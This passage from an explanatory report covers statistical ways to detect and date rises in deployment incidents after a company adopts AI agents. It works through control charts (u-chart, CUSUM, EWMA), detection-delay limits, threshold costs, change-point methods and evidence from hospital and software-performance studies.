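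That pair of charts comes from *Large-scale empirical optimisation of statistical control charts* (Ilieş, Anderson and colleagues), which used 12 years of data from 58 American hospitals. Epidemiologists rated 2,709 signals as needing action or not, without knowing which chart had produced them. The researchers then searched more than 32 million pairs of charts for the best match to these ratings. The best pair used moving averages over 6 and 12 months, with limits at only one standard deviation, and outperformed the more common charts. It caught 90% of the increases that needed action, but even after this search, 44% of its signals needed none.

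Two large randomised trials tested whether such charts make patients safer. *Early recognition and response to increases in surgical site infections* (Baker, Ilieş and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that added weekly charts to the usual surveillance in 29 American hospitals and covered 237,704 operations. Groups of procedures switched to the charts at random dates until all had them. The charts led to 74 formal investigations, compared with 24 from traditional methods, and uncovered many more lapses in good practice. But infections did not fall. They followed 0.87% of operations with the charts and 0.79% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

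Duclos, Chollet and colleagues (2020) reported a better result in *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts*. They randomly assigned 20 French surgical departments to receive quarterly charts and 20 to continue as usual, and analysed 155,362 patients. The charts showed the proportion of patients with each bad outcome, with limits at three standard deviations and the two-out-of-three rule. The odds of a major adverse event, such as death or a second operation, fell by 11% in departments with charts relative to those without. Most of that difference arose because the unadjusted rate of major adverse events rose from 11.0% to 12.0% in departments without charts, while it barely changed in departments with them, from 10.9% to 11.1%.

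Besides the charts, each French department had a pair of trained staff who led meetings about the results, kept a log of changes and drew up an improvement plan. Departments that followed the programme closely improved the most. Duclos and colleagues acknowledge that the attention to quality, rather than the charts, may have produced the benefit. A software company would probably gain little from an alarm unless it had already decided who would investigate and what they could do, such as requiring a second reviewer or pausing the agents on the affected service.

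## Cumulative charts for small shifts, and how long detection takes

In case B, the example company would have 8 incidents a week at its old risk but has 12, and its u-chart takes about 10 weeks to signal. The chart is slow because it uses only one week's count at a time. A single week with 14 incidents is weak evidence that risk has risen. Three such weeks in a month would be strong evidence, but the chart still wouldn't signal, because none of them reaches the required 17 incidents.

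Adding weeks together makes a real rise easier to detect because the excess grows faster than chance variation. In case B, one week has 4 incidents more than the expected 8, an excess of 1.4 standard deviations. Eight weeks have 32 more than the expected 64, an excess of 4 standard deviations. The number of weeks to add is hard to choose, because a total over too few weeks misses a modest rise and one over too many dilutes a recent rise with the normal weeks before it.

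### The CUSUM chart

The British statistician E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 with the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. It converts each week's count into a score that measures the evidence for a higher rate, and keeps a running total of the scores.

The score comes from the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the week's count at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one. For a week with x incidents, the Poisson formula gives

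[e^(−12) × 12^x / x!] / [e^(−8) × 8^x / x!] = 1.5^x × e^(−4)

Ratios from separate weeks multiply, so their logarithms add. Taking the natural logarithm gives the week's score:

score = 0.405 × incidents − 4

A week with 10 or more incidents has a positive score and a week with 9 or fewer has a negative one. The company adds each score to the running total, resets the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, here 4. In the ten invented weeks below, the company is in case A for the first five and case B from week 6.

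| Week | Incidents | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 6 | −1.57 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 5 | −1.98 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | −1.17 | 0 |
| 6 | 14 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 10 | 0.05 | 1.72 |
| 8 | 12 | 0.86 | 2.58 |
| 9 | 8 | −0.76 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 16 | 2.48 | 4.30 (alarm) |

The CUSUM signals in the fifth week of case B, although no week reached the u-chart's limit and week 9 looked normal. With a threshold of 4, the CUSUM takes about 5 weeks on average to detect case B and gives a false alarm about once every 300 weeks in case A. The u-chart takes twice as long and gives false alarms slightly more often, so switching to a CUSUM spares the company about 20 extra incidents.

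The reset at zero is essential because without it, the total would fall by an average of 0.76 a week in case A and reach about −15 after 20 weeks. If case B then began, the total would take 17 weeks to climb back to zero. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, call this decline building up credit. They tested its effect on a chart popular with surgeons, which plots expected minus actual deaths and has no reset. In one set of simulations, 10% of patients normally died, but patients 94 to 99 all died. At patient 100, the CUSUM was beyond its limit in every simulation, while the surgeons' chart was beyond its limit in only 32%.

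The scores also depend on the size of rise the company wants to detect. If a chart is designed for a 50% rise, its total tends to climb only when the rate has risen by more than about 23%, so it detects smaller rises poorly. Steiner and Woodall give an example in which mortality rises from 10% to 12.5%. Neither of the two CUSUMs they simulated was much use for such a small change after only a hundred patients. The one designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death was beyond its limit in 12% of simulations, and the one designed for the actual rise was beyond its limit in 15%.

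Another option is to estimate the size of the rise from the data. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022) does this for medical failures by considering each possible start date for the rise and dividing observed failures by expected failures since then. This avoids the delay caused by guessing the size wrong, but needs much more computation. For weekly incident counts, running two CUSUMs is simpler, with one designed for a 50% rise, the other for a 20% rise, and thresholds set so that the two together have an acceptable false-alarm interval.

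### The EWMA chart

The exponentially weighted moving average chart, or EWMA, combines weeks in a different way. It plots an average in which recent weeks count most:

new average = w × this week's count + (1 − w) × old average

With w = 0.2, this week has a weight of 20%, last week 16%, the week before 12.8%, and so on. Once the chart has been running for a while, the standard deviation of the average is √(w / (2 − w)) times that of a single week. In case A, that is one third of 2.83, or 0.94, so a limit three standard deviations above 8 is about 10.8.

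If the average starts at 8, then over the ten weeks above it reaches 7.8 by week 5 and 10.7 by week 10, just below the limit. This limit produces fewer false alarms than the CUSUM's threshold of 4, so the comparison slightly favours the CUSUM. When both charts are set to give false alarms equally often, they usually detect a lasting rise about equally fast.

The main advantage of the EWMA is that it is easy to read. An average of 10.7 is a rough estimate of the current number of incidents a week, whereas a CUSUM total of 4.3 means little to most managers. The EWMA also works well when the size of the rise is unknown or the rate drifts slowly upwards. A smaller w makes it more sensitive to small rises and slower to react to large ones, and with w = 1 it becomes an ordinary Shewhart chart.

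The EWMA chart has a limited form of the credit problem. After several unusually good weeks the average may be at 6.5, so a new rise takes longer to bring it near the limit. The CUSUM is better when the company knows what size of rise matters and wants an alarm as soon as possible. Hospitals seem to share this preference. Woodall's *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance* found CUSUMs in wide use and EWMA charts very rare.

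The u-chart is still useful alongside either chart because it can immediately flag a week when incidents jump to 20, and it is easier to explain. A company can run a u-chart for spikes and a CUSUM for modest, lasting rises, as long as it counts the false alarms from both.

### Changing exposure and predicted risk

The company's deployments vary from week to week, so the CUSUM needs a score that varies with them. If R is the ratio of the higher rate to the expected one,

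score = incidents × ln R − (R − 1) × expected incidents

With R = 1.5 and 400 deployments at a 2% risk, the expected number of incidents is 8 and the score is 0.405 × incidents − 4, as before. In a holiday week with 200 deployments, the expected number is 4, so the company subtracts only 2. Six incidents would then raise the total by 0.43, although in a normal week they would lower it by 1.57.

The expected number can also come from a risk model, for example by adding up the frozen logistic regression's predicted risks for all the week's changes. In the earlier example, the shift towards payment work raised the expected number in case B from 8 to 10. A week with 12 incidents would then score 0.405 × 12 − 5, or about −0.1, so a CUSUM designed for a 50% rise would rarely signal. This is correct because similar changes have become only 20% riskier. To detect the 20% rise, the company needs a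 chart with R = 1.2, which would take about 16 weeks on average to signal if set to give one false alarm every 270 weeks.

A company can also update the chart after every deployment, which according to Woodall is more efficient than grouping events into arbitrary periods. In a chart designed to detect a rise in risk from 2% to 3%, a failed deployment scores ln(0.03/0.02) = 0.405 and a successful one scores ln(0.97/0.98) = −0.010. The example company would detect the rise a few days sooner at most, and no sooner if staff took that long to report incidents.

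### Charts of surgical deaths

Surgeons have used risk-adjusted CUSUMs for more than two decades, and they face a similar problem. Some patients are much more likely to die than others, and the hardest cases often go to the most experienced surgeons.

Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, developed the method using data on 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998. They fitted a risk model to the first two years and used it to score each later patient. The predicted risk of death within 30 days ranged from 2.5% to 86%. On a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, a death added 0.67 to the total if the patient was in the lowest risk group, but only 0.26 if the patient was at much higher risk, because that death was less surprising.

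The researchers set the threshold to give a false alarm about once in 9,600 patients, or every nine years at that centre. If the odds of death doubled, the chart would take an average of 215 patients to signal. A CUSUM that added up actual minus expected deaths would take 485 with the same false-alarm rate. Both charts use the same outcomes and risk model, so the difference comes entirely from how they score each patient.

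Without risk adjustment, the charts were misleading. Trainee surgeons had a mortality rate of 2.5%, compared with 6.6% for the whole centre, and their unadjusted chart signalled unusually good performance. One experienced surgeon's unadjusted chart signalled unusually poor performance. Both signals disappeared after adjustment, because the trainees operated on low-risk patients and the experienced surgeon on high-risk ones.

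Risk adjustment can also introduce errors. Steiner and colleagues warn that surgeons who judge some risk factors themselves can overstate them, knowingly or not, and so always seem to do better than predicted. A company should therefore calculate predicted risk from the code and the affected service, rather than from a risk label that the change's author, human or AI, can choose.

A well-known test of these charts concerns Harold Shipman, an English family doctor convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 of his patients. A witness statement to Britain's Thirlwall Inquiry describes a retrospective CUSUM analysis of deaths among the elderly patients of 1,009 family doctors. Between 1993 and 1999, the charts of 12 doctors, including Shipman, crossed the threshold. Shipman's crossed it about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. The other 11 doctors worked in areas with more care homes than average,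 which explained the extra deaths.

However, the date of the signal depends heavily on the comparison. In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) used a closely related method and found that it could have raised an alarm about Shipman in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the doctors they compared him with. They also found that the method could have raised an alarm about children's heart surgery in Bristol after publication of the 1991 national register of heart operations, and their data on those operations continue until 1995.

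These analyses are retrospective, and the researchers knew which doctor and which hospital had caused concern. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* reports a broader test on 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts. Its sequential method flagged three hospitals over six hospital-years, while the state's own reports flagged two hospitals over five. The similar totals are reassuring, but the comparison used yearly classifications, so it is weak evidence that the method would have given earlier warning.

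### The limit on detection delay

The mathematics of weekly incident counts makes even a more sophisticated chart very unlikely to detect case B in a week or two.

The limit depends on how much evidence each week supplies. In case B, the average score is

12 × 0.4055 − 4 = 0.866

Statisticians call this average the information per week, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To keep false alarms rare, a chart has to wait until it has accumulated enough evidence. The classical approximation is

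detection delay ≈ ln(false-alarm interval) / information per period

For one false alarm in 270 weeks, this gives 5.6 / 0.866, or about 6.5 weeks.

*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) recounts the history of this result. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no method can do better as the false-alarm interval becomes very long, and that Page's CUSUM reaches the limit. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal for any false-alarm interval. Both results concern the worst case, in which the shift happens when the evidence so far is least helpful, and they assume that the analyst knows both rates. The Shiryaev–Roberts method can be faster on average if the shift comes long after monitoring begins, but the CUSUM is faster if the shift comes early, so the CUSUM suits a company that starts monitoring on the day it adopts agents.

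The formula is a first-order approximation that overstates the delay at realistic false-alarm intervals. A closer calculation for case B gives about 5 weeks. The delay is shorter partly because the last week's score usually carries the total well past the threshold, so the threshold can be lower than the formula assumes. The table compares the two estimates of the delay for CUSUMs designed to detect different rises from 8 incidents a week, allowing one false alarm in 270 weeks.

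| Rise in risk | Information per week | First-order delay | Closer calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.039 | 145 weeks | 44 weeks |
| 20% | 0.150 | 37 weeks | 19 weeks |
| 50% | 0.866 | 6.5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 100% | 3.09 | 1.8 weeks | 2 weeks |

The information grows roughly with the square of the rise, so small rises are disproportionately hard to detect. Detecting a 10% rise takes most of a year, even with the best possible chart and a perfectly known baseline. Making the false-alarm interval ten times longer adds less than three weeks to the delay in case B, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the interval.

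The information is also proportional to the expected number of incidents. At the same risk per deployment, detecting the same percentage rise takes about twice as long in a service with half as many deployments. Other kinds of data can supply evidence very quickly. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies Lorden's limit to language models that begin to make up facts in the middle of an answer. It estimates that its 33 measurements of the model provide about 3.5 units of information per token, four times as much as a week of incidents in case B. At that rate, the limit on detection delay is between one and two tokens.

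### Severe incidents

Managers care most about severe incidents, but these supply the least information. Suppose the example company expects one a month and accepts one false alarm every five years, or 60 months. If the rate rises by half, the information is 1.5 × 0.4055 − 0.5, or about 0.108 a month. Dividing ln 60, which is 4.09, by this rate gives a first-order detection delay of about 38 months. If the incident rate doubles, the information is 0.386 a month and the delay is about 11 months.

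These are again first-order approximations, and they greatly overestimate the delays here because a false-alarm interval of 60 months is short compared with the delays. The closer calculation gives about 12 months for the 50% rise and 5.6 months for the doubling. Even so, a company that relied on severe incidents would take a year, on average, to notice that its AI agents had made them 50% more frequent, and by then it would have had about 18 incidents instead of 12.

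An alarm after 12 months would also be fairly weak evidence. With a false-alarm interval of 60 months, a company whose risk had not changed would have roughly a one-in-six chance of an alarm in its first year.

Counts of severe incidents alone can therefore give early warning only of a very large rise. Switching to another chart won't solve this problem, because the CUSUM is already optimal for these counts. The company needs to track more frequent events that predict severe incidents, such as minor incidents, rollbacks or errors in agents' individual actions. It should still chart severe incidents, because they show whether a rise in the more frequent events matters to users.

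### Setting the threshold

SAS, a statistical software company, lists three ways to design a CUSUM: from its average run lengths, from error probabilities or from costs. Woodall argues against using error probabilities, such as the usual 5%, because any chart that runs long enough will give a false alarm. It is more useful to ask how often false alarms occur and how long detection takes.

A threshold that works for one process can't simply be copied to another. Steiner and Woodall's threshold of 2.9 gives a false alarm about every 1,300 patients when 5% of patients are expected to die, while the example company's threshold of 4 gives one every 300 weeks. Textbook defaults can't simply be copied either. A common design in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* has a threshold of 5 and a false-alarm interval of 465 points, but it measures the total in standard deviations and assumes normally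 distributed data.

To calculate the false-alarm interval for a given threshold, Steiner and colleagues divide the range from zero to the threshold into a few hundred steps. They calculate the probability of moving from each step to every other, then solve a set of linear equations for the average time to an alarm. Repeating the calculation with the higher rate gives the detection delay. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of Poisson CUSUM control charts* documents a function in R, a free statistics program, that does this for Poisson counts.

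The company then has to choose a balance between false alarms and delay. Suppose each incident costs it $10,000, so case B costs an extra $40,000 a week until someone notices. A needless halt, in which the company pauses its agents and later finds nothing wrong, costs $120,000. The company expects a decline as large as case B about once every two years and assumes it can stop the decline as soon as the alarm sounds.

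| Threshold | False-alarm interval | Mean delay, case B | Yearly cost if each false alarm causes a halt | Yearly cost if each false alarm causes an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 weeks | 3.0 weeks | $240,000 | $80,000 |
| 3 | 110 weeks | 4.1 weeks | $140,000 | $90,000 |
| 4 | 300 weeks | 5.3 weeks | $130,000 | $110,000 |
| 5 | 850 weeks | 6.4 weeks | $140,000 | $130,000 |

Each yearly cost is the cost of false alarms plus the cost of undetected declines. With a threshold of 4, a false alarm causes a halt about every six years, which costs an average of $21,000 a year. A decline happens once every two years on average and lasts 5.3 weeks at $40,000 a week, which adds $106,000 a year. The total is about $130,000, the lowest in that column.

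A company can estimate the best interval without a table. Raising the threshold by 1 multiplies the false-alarm interval by about 2.7 and adds about 1/0.866 weeks to the delay. Balancing the two costs gives

best false-alarm interval ≈ information per week × weeks between declines × (cost of a false alarm / weekly cost of a decline)

which here is 0.866 × 104 × 3, or about 270 weeks. The company will know these inputs only roughly, but this matters less than it might seem. If it overestimates the cost of a halt by a factor of two, it will choose a false-alarm interval twice as long as it should, which adds less than a week to the delay.

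The last column of the table assumes that an alarm only leads engineers to review recent incidents. This response is cheaper, at $16,000, so the best threshold falls to 2. It therefore makes sense to use two thresholds on the same chart. When the chart reaches 2, engineers investigate while the agents keep working. If it reaches 4, the company pauses the agents or requires an extra reviewer, unless the investigation has already found another cause.

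All these figures assume Poisson counts and an accurate baseline. A CUSUM is sensitive to errors in both because it accumulates them. If the variance is twice the Poisson figure, the false-alarm interval at a threshold of 4 falls from about 300 weeks to less than a year. Dividing every score by 2 roughly restores the interval but nearly doubles the delay in case B. If the company's 52 baseline weeks had slightly fewer incidents than usual by chance, and its true average was 4.28 a week instead of 4, the false-alarm interval would fall to about 100 weeks. Before relying on a threshold, the company should recalculate the interval with a baseline rate one standard error higher and decide whether the result is acceptable.

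## Change-point methods for dating a shift

In the ten-week example above, the CUSUM raised its alarm in week 10, but deployments had been riskier since week 6. A company learns from an alarm only that something has probably changed. To look for a cause, it also needs to estimate when the change began, so that it can compare that date with the dates of tool rollouts, model releases, reorganisations and release freezes.

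A change-point analysis estimates that date from the same counts. *Change Point Estimation in Monitoring Survival Time* reports two simulations in which a CUSUM detected a change in patients' survival times 339 and 151 observations after it happened. The change-point analysis then placed both changes close to their true dates. But survival times had changed by a factor of four, and few companies will see a shift that large.

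### Dating a single shift

The simplest method tries every possible start date and measures how much better the data fit two failure rates, one before and one after, than a single rate. If x incidents occur in n deployments at risk r, the logarithm of the Poisson probability is x ln r − rn, plus a constant. This is largest when r = x/n. With each rate set to its best value, the rn terms add up to the total number of incidents in both models, so they cancel. Twice the remaining difference is the gain:

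gain = 2 × [x₁ ln(r₁/r) + x₂ ln(r₂/r)]

where x₁ and r₁ are the incidents and rate before the split, x₂ and r₂ are those after it, and r is the overall rate. *Segmentation and Estimation of Change-point Models* (2016) gives a general form that also covers other distributions.

The example company had 208 incidents in 10,400 deployments in its baseline period, then 100 incidents in ten weeks with agents, at 400 deployments a week. If the new rate began in week 6, there were 248 incidents in 12,400 deployments before it (2.0%) and 60 in 2,000 after it (3.0%). The overall rate is 308/14,400, or 2.139%, so

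gain = 2 × [248 × ln(2.0/2.139) + 60 × ln(3.0/2.139)] = 2 × (−16.65 + 20.30) = 7.3

| First week at new rate | Incidents that week | Rate before | Rate after | Gain | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.00% | 2.50% | 3.3 | 5% |
| 2 | 6 | 2.02% | 2.50% | 2.8 | 4% |
| 3 | 12 | 2.00% | 2.63% | 4.3 | 8% |
| 4 | 5 | 2.03% | 2.57% | 2.9 | 4% |
| 5 | 7 | 2.01% | 2.79% | 5.3 | 13% |
| 6 | 14 | 2.00% | 3.00% | 7.3 | 35% |
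| 7 | 10 | 2.05% | 2.88% | 4.2 | 7% |
| 8 | 12 | 2.06% | 3.00% | 4.1 | 7% |
| 9 | 8 | 2.09% | 3.00% | 2.6 | 3% |
| 10 | 16 | 2.09% | 4.00% | 5.3 | 13% |

Week 6 has the largest gain and is the correct answer. The last column gives the approximate probability that the shift began in each week, assuming it began in one of these ten and each was equally likely beforehand. Each probability is that week's e^(gain/2) divided by the sum of e^(gain/2) for all ten weeks. The company would have to list eight of the ten weeks to be 90% sure of including the true date.

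More data makes it clearer that a shift happened but soon stops improving the estimate of its date, because the weeks closest to the shift contain most of the information about when it began. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, 2022) shows that the accuracy of the date depends mainly on the size of the shift. For a rise from 8 to 12 incidents a week, even with years of data before and after the shift, the estimated date would be exactly the right week only about 40% of the time and within five weeks of it about 90% of the time. For a rise of 20%, it would be within about six months 90% of the time.

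The estimated size of the shift also tends to be too large, because the analyst picks the split where the difference looks greatest and reports it only if it passes a test. In one of Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz's simulations, where the test detected the shift only about half the time, the average estimate was 62% too high. In two others, where the test almost always detected it, the average estimate was 6% to 7% too high.

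Dating a shift after an alarm is also difficult because the alarm may be false. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, prove that if a chart is certain to give a false alarm eventually, no method can produce a range of pre-alarm dates that is guaranteed to contain the true date 95% of the time. Their method gives this guarantee only for alarms that follow a real change. It works with any chart, but its simplest version requires the analyst to know the distribution of the data before the change. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) removes that requirement.

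### Why the best split needs a higher bar

If nothing has changed, the gain for a start date chosen in advance exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. But the largest gain across many possible start dates exceeds 3.84 much more often. If the company had only the ten weeks with agents and no baseline, week 6 would still be the best start date, with a gain of 4.0, which looks significant by the usual 3.84 threshold.

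A permutation test corrects for the search. The analyst shuffles the ten counts, finds the best split again, and repeats this a few thousand times. About a third of the shuffled series have a best gain of at least 4.0, so these ten weeks alone are very weak evidence of a shift. The CUSUM could raise an alarm on the same counts because it also used the old rate from the baseline.

Shuffling works here because every week has 400 deployments. When exposure varies, the analyst can instead keep each week's deployments and distribute the incidents among them at random. Doing this with the baseline included gives different answers depending on how many start dates the company considers:

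- If it named week 6 in advance, a gain of 7.3 or more would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time.
- If it allowed any of the ten weeks with agents, the chance would be about 4%.
- If it searched all 61 possible splits, including those in the baseline, the chance would be roughly 15%.

A quicker alternative is to accept a split only if its gain exceeds a fixed penalty. A common choice for n observations is 2 ln n, or 8.3 for the company's 62 weeks, so week 6 would narrowly fail. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz found this penalty stricter than necessary for a single shift and suggest setting the threshold by simulation. They also found that false change points cluster near the beginning and end of a series, so a company looking for recent trouble will see many of them in its latest weeks. Requiring at least four weeks on each side of a split, for example, would exclude week 10 from the table.

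### Several shifts

A company's failure rate may change more than once, for example rising when it starts using AI agents and falling when it adds a second reviewer. Binary segmentation, the best-known method for finding several changes, first finds the best single split. If that split improves the fit by more than the penalty, the method divides the series there and repeats the search in each part, stopping when no further split meets this test.

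Binary segmentation is fast but can miss a rise that the company later reverses. Suppose incidents average 8 a week for 20 weeks, 12 for the next 15 and 8 for another 20. If every week matched its average, the best single split would have a gain of only 4.2, because one side of it always mixes high and low weeks. With a penalty of 2 ln 55, or 8.0, per split, the method stops there and reports no change. But making both splits would have a gain of 18.1, more than their combined penalty of 16.0.

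PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) avoids this by finding the best combination of splits. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, define the cost of a segment as, for example, minus twice its log-likelihood, and look for the segments with the lowest total cost plus a penalty for each change. The algorithm goes through the series one week at a time:

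1. For each earlier week t, it takes the lowest total cost up to t, then adds the cost of a single segment from t to the present and one penalty.
2. It keeps the t with the lowest result as the most recent change point.
3. It permanently discards any t that is already so costly, even without the penalty, that it could never be the best choice later.

The third step saves time without changing the answer. In simulations by Killick and colleagues, PELT was substantially more accurate than binary segmentation, though usually slower. Speed doesn't matter for 62 weekly counts, because there are fewer than 2,000 possible segments. The choice of penalty matters far more, because the method will report many false changes if the penalty is too small and miss real shifts if it is too large.

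### Bayesian online detection

These methods go back over a complete series. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead update the probability of a recent change with each new observation. They track the run length, the time since the last change, and keep a probability for every possible value. With weekly data, each update has five steps:

1. For each run length, calculate the probability of this week's count using only the weeks in that run.
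2. Multiply the run's old probability by this result and by 1 − H, where H is the assumed chance of a change in any week. This is the case in which the run continues, so its length increases by one.
3. Multiply the same two probabilities by H instead, and add the results for all run lengths. This is the case in which a change occurs and the run length returns to zero.
4. Divide everything by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.
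5. Add this week's incidents and deployments to each run's totals, ready for the next prediction.

A run length of zero means that a new run begins with the next observation. The probability of a zero run length is always H, however surprising this week's count is, and only later counts can raise or lower the probability that a change occurred at this point. The method also needs a prior distribution for the new rate, because a new run has no data yet.

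H, the hazard rate, is 1/λ if the company expects a change every λ weeks on average. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) notes that a smaller λ makes the method more sensitive. Suppose the company treats its old rate of 8 incidents a week as known and gives the new rate an exponential prior with a mean of 10. After the ten weeks in the table, the probability that the rate changed during them is about 5% if λ is 500 weeks, 20% if it is 100 and 60% if it is 20. The company should therefore base λ on its own history and report how the probability varies with λ.

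Early estimates can also be unstable. *Lagged Exact Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Parameter Estimation* (2017) applied this kind of method to yearly counts of British coal-mining disasters. The most likely run length fluctuated when estimated immediately, but was steady when estimated after another 15 years of data.

### Experience with software performance tests

Software companies have used change-point methods mainly to find changes that make their programs slower. The database company MongoDB runs thousands of speed tests as its code changes. It used to raise an alert whenever a result moved by more than a set percentage, usually 10%. Over five months, this produced 2,393 automatic tickets, from which staff extracted 24 useful ones.

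Daly, Brown and colleagues (2020) describe its replacement in *The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions*. It is based on an algorithm called E-Divisive means, which tries every possible split in the series of results and compares how much results differ across the split with how much they differ within each side. The algorithm accepts the best split if it is significant in a permutation test, then searches each side for further splits. In three months of 2019, this left staff with 178 code versions to review, of which 126 matched a ticket for a performance change.

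The new system usually took five to six days to report a slowdown, because the algorithm needs several results after a change to detect it. Daly and colleagues also expect change points to move or disappear as more data arrive. Anyone using a change point's date to investigate an AI rollout should recalculate it a few weeks later.

DataStax, another database company, built a tool called Hunter on MongoDB's code. Fleming, Kołaczkowski and colleagues (2023) found in *Hunter* that the permutation test's random shuffling could change the results from one run to the next. In 100 runs on the same test data, the original algorithm found four change points in 43 runs, three in 50 and none in 7. Hunter instead uses a t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, which gives the same answer every time.

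DataStax began with 14 daily results per test, found this far too few and moved to about 30. One team still received an average of three false change points a month because its hardware was unstable, but had none after moving its tests to the cloud. To measure accuracy, the researchers slowed a database at known times and took a reading every second. Hunter's F1 score was 0.15 when a detection had to be within one second of the true change, and 0.61 when it could be up to four seconds away. Hunter outperformed PELT in these tests, though such comparisons depend on the data and settings.

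Two larger comparisons appeared in 2026. *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (Costa, Tucci and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 methods on data from MongoDB and two other large systems, using change points that experts had marked by eye. With default settings, the average F1 score was 0.70, and binary segmentation did best despite its theoretical weakness. With the best settings for each series, the average rose to 0.90, but choosing those settings requires already knowing the change points.

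In *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla*, Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues (2026) examined a year of alerts at Mozilla and found that at least 12.5% of 3,912 alert groups were false. They then compared detection methods on 174 time series that Mozilla's engineers had marked.

| Method, with default settings | Share of detections that were correct | Share of marked changes found | F1 |
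|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's existing t-test | 99% | 58% | 0.71 |
| MongoDB's algorithm | 79% | 73% | 0.73 |
| Binary segmentation | 86% | 59% | 0.68 |
| PELT | 75% | 63% | 0.64 |
| Bayesian online detection | 58% | 80% | 0.63 |
| CUSUM | 17% | 52% | 0.22 |

Requiring three of four tuned methods to agree raised the F1 score to 0.78. The CUSUM's poor result is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the study tested how well methods date changes and a CUSUM is designed to detect them. A detection counted only if it was within five data points of the marked change, and a CUSUM often signals later than that.

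The experts often disagreed too. In the study by Costa and colleagues, experts marked 5,815 distinct change points, but all five who examined a series agreed on only 618 of them. The methods would probably do worse on incident counts. At MongoDB, most speed tests vary by less than 10% between runs, while the standard deviation of the example company's weekly incident count in case A is 35% of the mean. Costa and colleagues also excluded any series with fewer than 50 points, which is almost a year of weekly counts.

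### Gradual, correlated and sparse data

All these methods look for a sudden step, but developers often hand work to AI gradually, as Honeycomb's did. If the average rises steadily from 8 to 12 incidents a week over 26 weeks, the best split will tend to fall near the middle, about three months after the rise began. An analyst might then wrongly rule out a tool that the company introduced at the start. Fitting a sloping line as well as a step is worthwhile, but it won't always show whether the change was gradual or sudden. In this example, the slope's average advantage in gain is only about 3, no larger than its chance variation.

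Autocorrelation, in which a bad week tends to follow another bad week, produces false change points. It can arise when one unresolved fault causes incidents for several weeks. *Change-Point Detection under Dependence Based on Two-Sample U-Statistics* (2013) reports simulations in which tests designed for independent data gave far too many false positives when autocorrelation was strong. If the correlation between successive weeks is 0.4 and fades steadily over longer gaps, the variance of a long-run average is about 2.3 times as large as for independent weeks. Dividing the company's gain of 7.3 by 2.3 leaves 3.1, which would not be significant even for a date chosen in advance. An ordinary permutation test doesn't solve this problem because shuffling individual weeks destroys the correlation, but shuffling blocks of several weeks preserves most of it.

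The estimated date of a shift is very imprecise when incidents are rare. Statisticians often test change-point methods on British coal-mining disasters between 1851 and 1962, which became much rarer in the late nineteenth century. *Semi-parametric Bayesian change-point model based on the Dirichlet process* (2018) estimates that the rate fell from about 3.0 a year to 0.9, most likely in 1890, with a 95% range from 1886 to 1896. If a service's severe incidents rose from 0.9 a month to 3.0, the problem would be the same with months in place of years, so the company could date even this tripling only to a range of about ten months.

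The coal data also show why a matching date doesn't prove a cause. Historical accounts often credit the Coal Mines Regulation Act of 1887 with the fall, but *Fast and scalable non-parametric Bayesian inference for Poisson point processes* (2018) lists other possible causes, including falling labour productivity from the end of the 1880s and the founding of the Miners' Federation in 1889. It adds that a more precise analysis would adjust for the size of the industry, just as counts of AI incidents need adjusting for the number of deployments. *Locally adaptive smoothing with Markov random fields and shrinkage priors* (2015) notes that some researchers have fitted a step and others a smooth decline. It favours a sharp drop, partly because that fits the known changes in safety rules. An analyst who uses the rules to choose the model can't then treat the date as independent evidence that the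 rules worked.

### Writing down candidate dates first

A company where a lot is happening can find an event to explain a shift at almost any date. Suppose notable events happen at random times, averaging one a month, and the company can date a shift to within five weeks either way. That 11-week window will contain 2.5 events on average, and has about a 92% chance of containing at least one, even if none of them affected reliability.

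Before anyone looks at the incident data, the company should write down every event that could plausibly have changed the failure rate. For each one, it should record the date, whether it expects the rate to rise or fall, and how soon. It can start from the dated list of events it already keeps with its incident records, then add the week when heavy AI use began and any changes in how staff record incidents.

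Suppose the example company's list has the arrival of agents in week 1, a reorganisation in week 5 and a new model in week 6. If the rise started at one of these events, the gains in the table give them probabilities of about 9%, 25% and 66%. The arrival of agents is therefore an unlikely start date, but the company can't yet tell whether the rise started with the reorganisation or the new model. If the best date had matched nothing on the list, the company should have reported that and treated any event it found afterwards as a hypothesis to test on new data.

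## Interrupted time series: did the rate move when AI tools arrived?

A change-point analysis searches the incident record for the date of a shift. A company that already knows when its AI use rose sharply can instead use an interrupted time series analysis to check whether the failure rate departed from its earlier trend at that date. The analyst models the trend before adoption, projects it forward to estimate what would have happened without AI, and measures how far the actual rate differs from the projection. Public health researchers often use this method to study laws that affect everyone at once, because there is no unaffected group for comparison.

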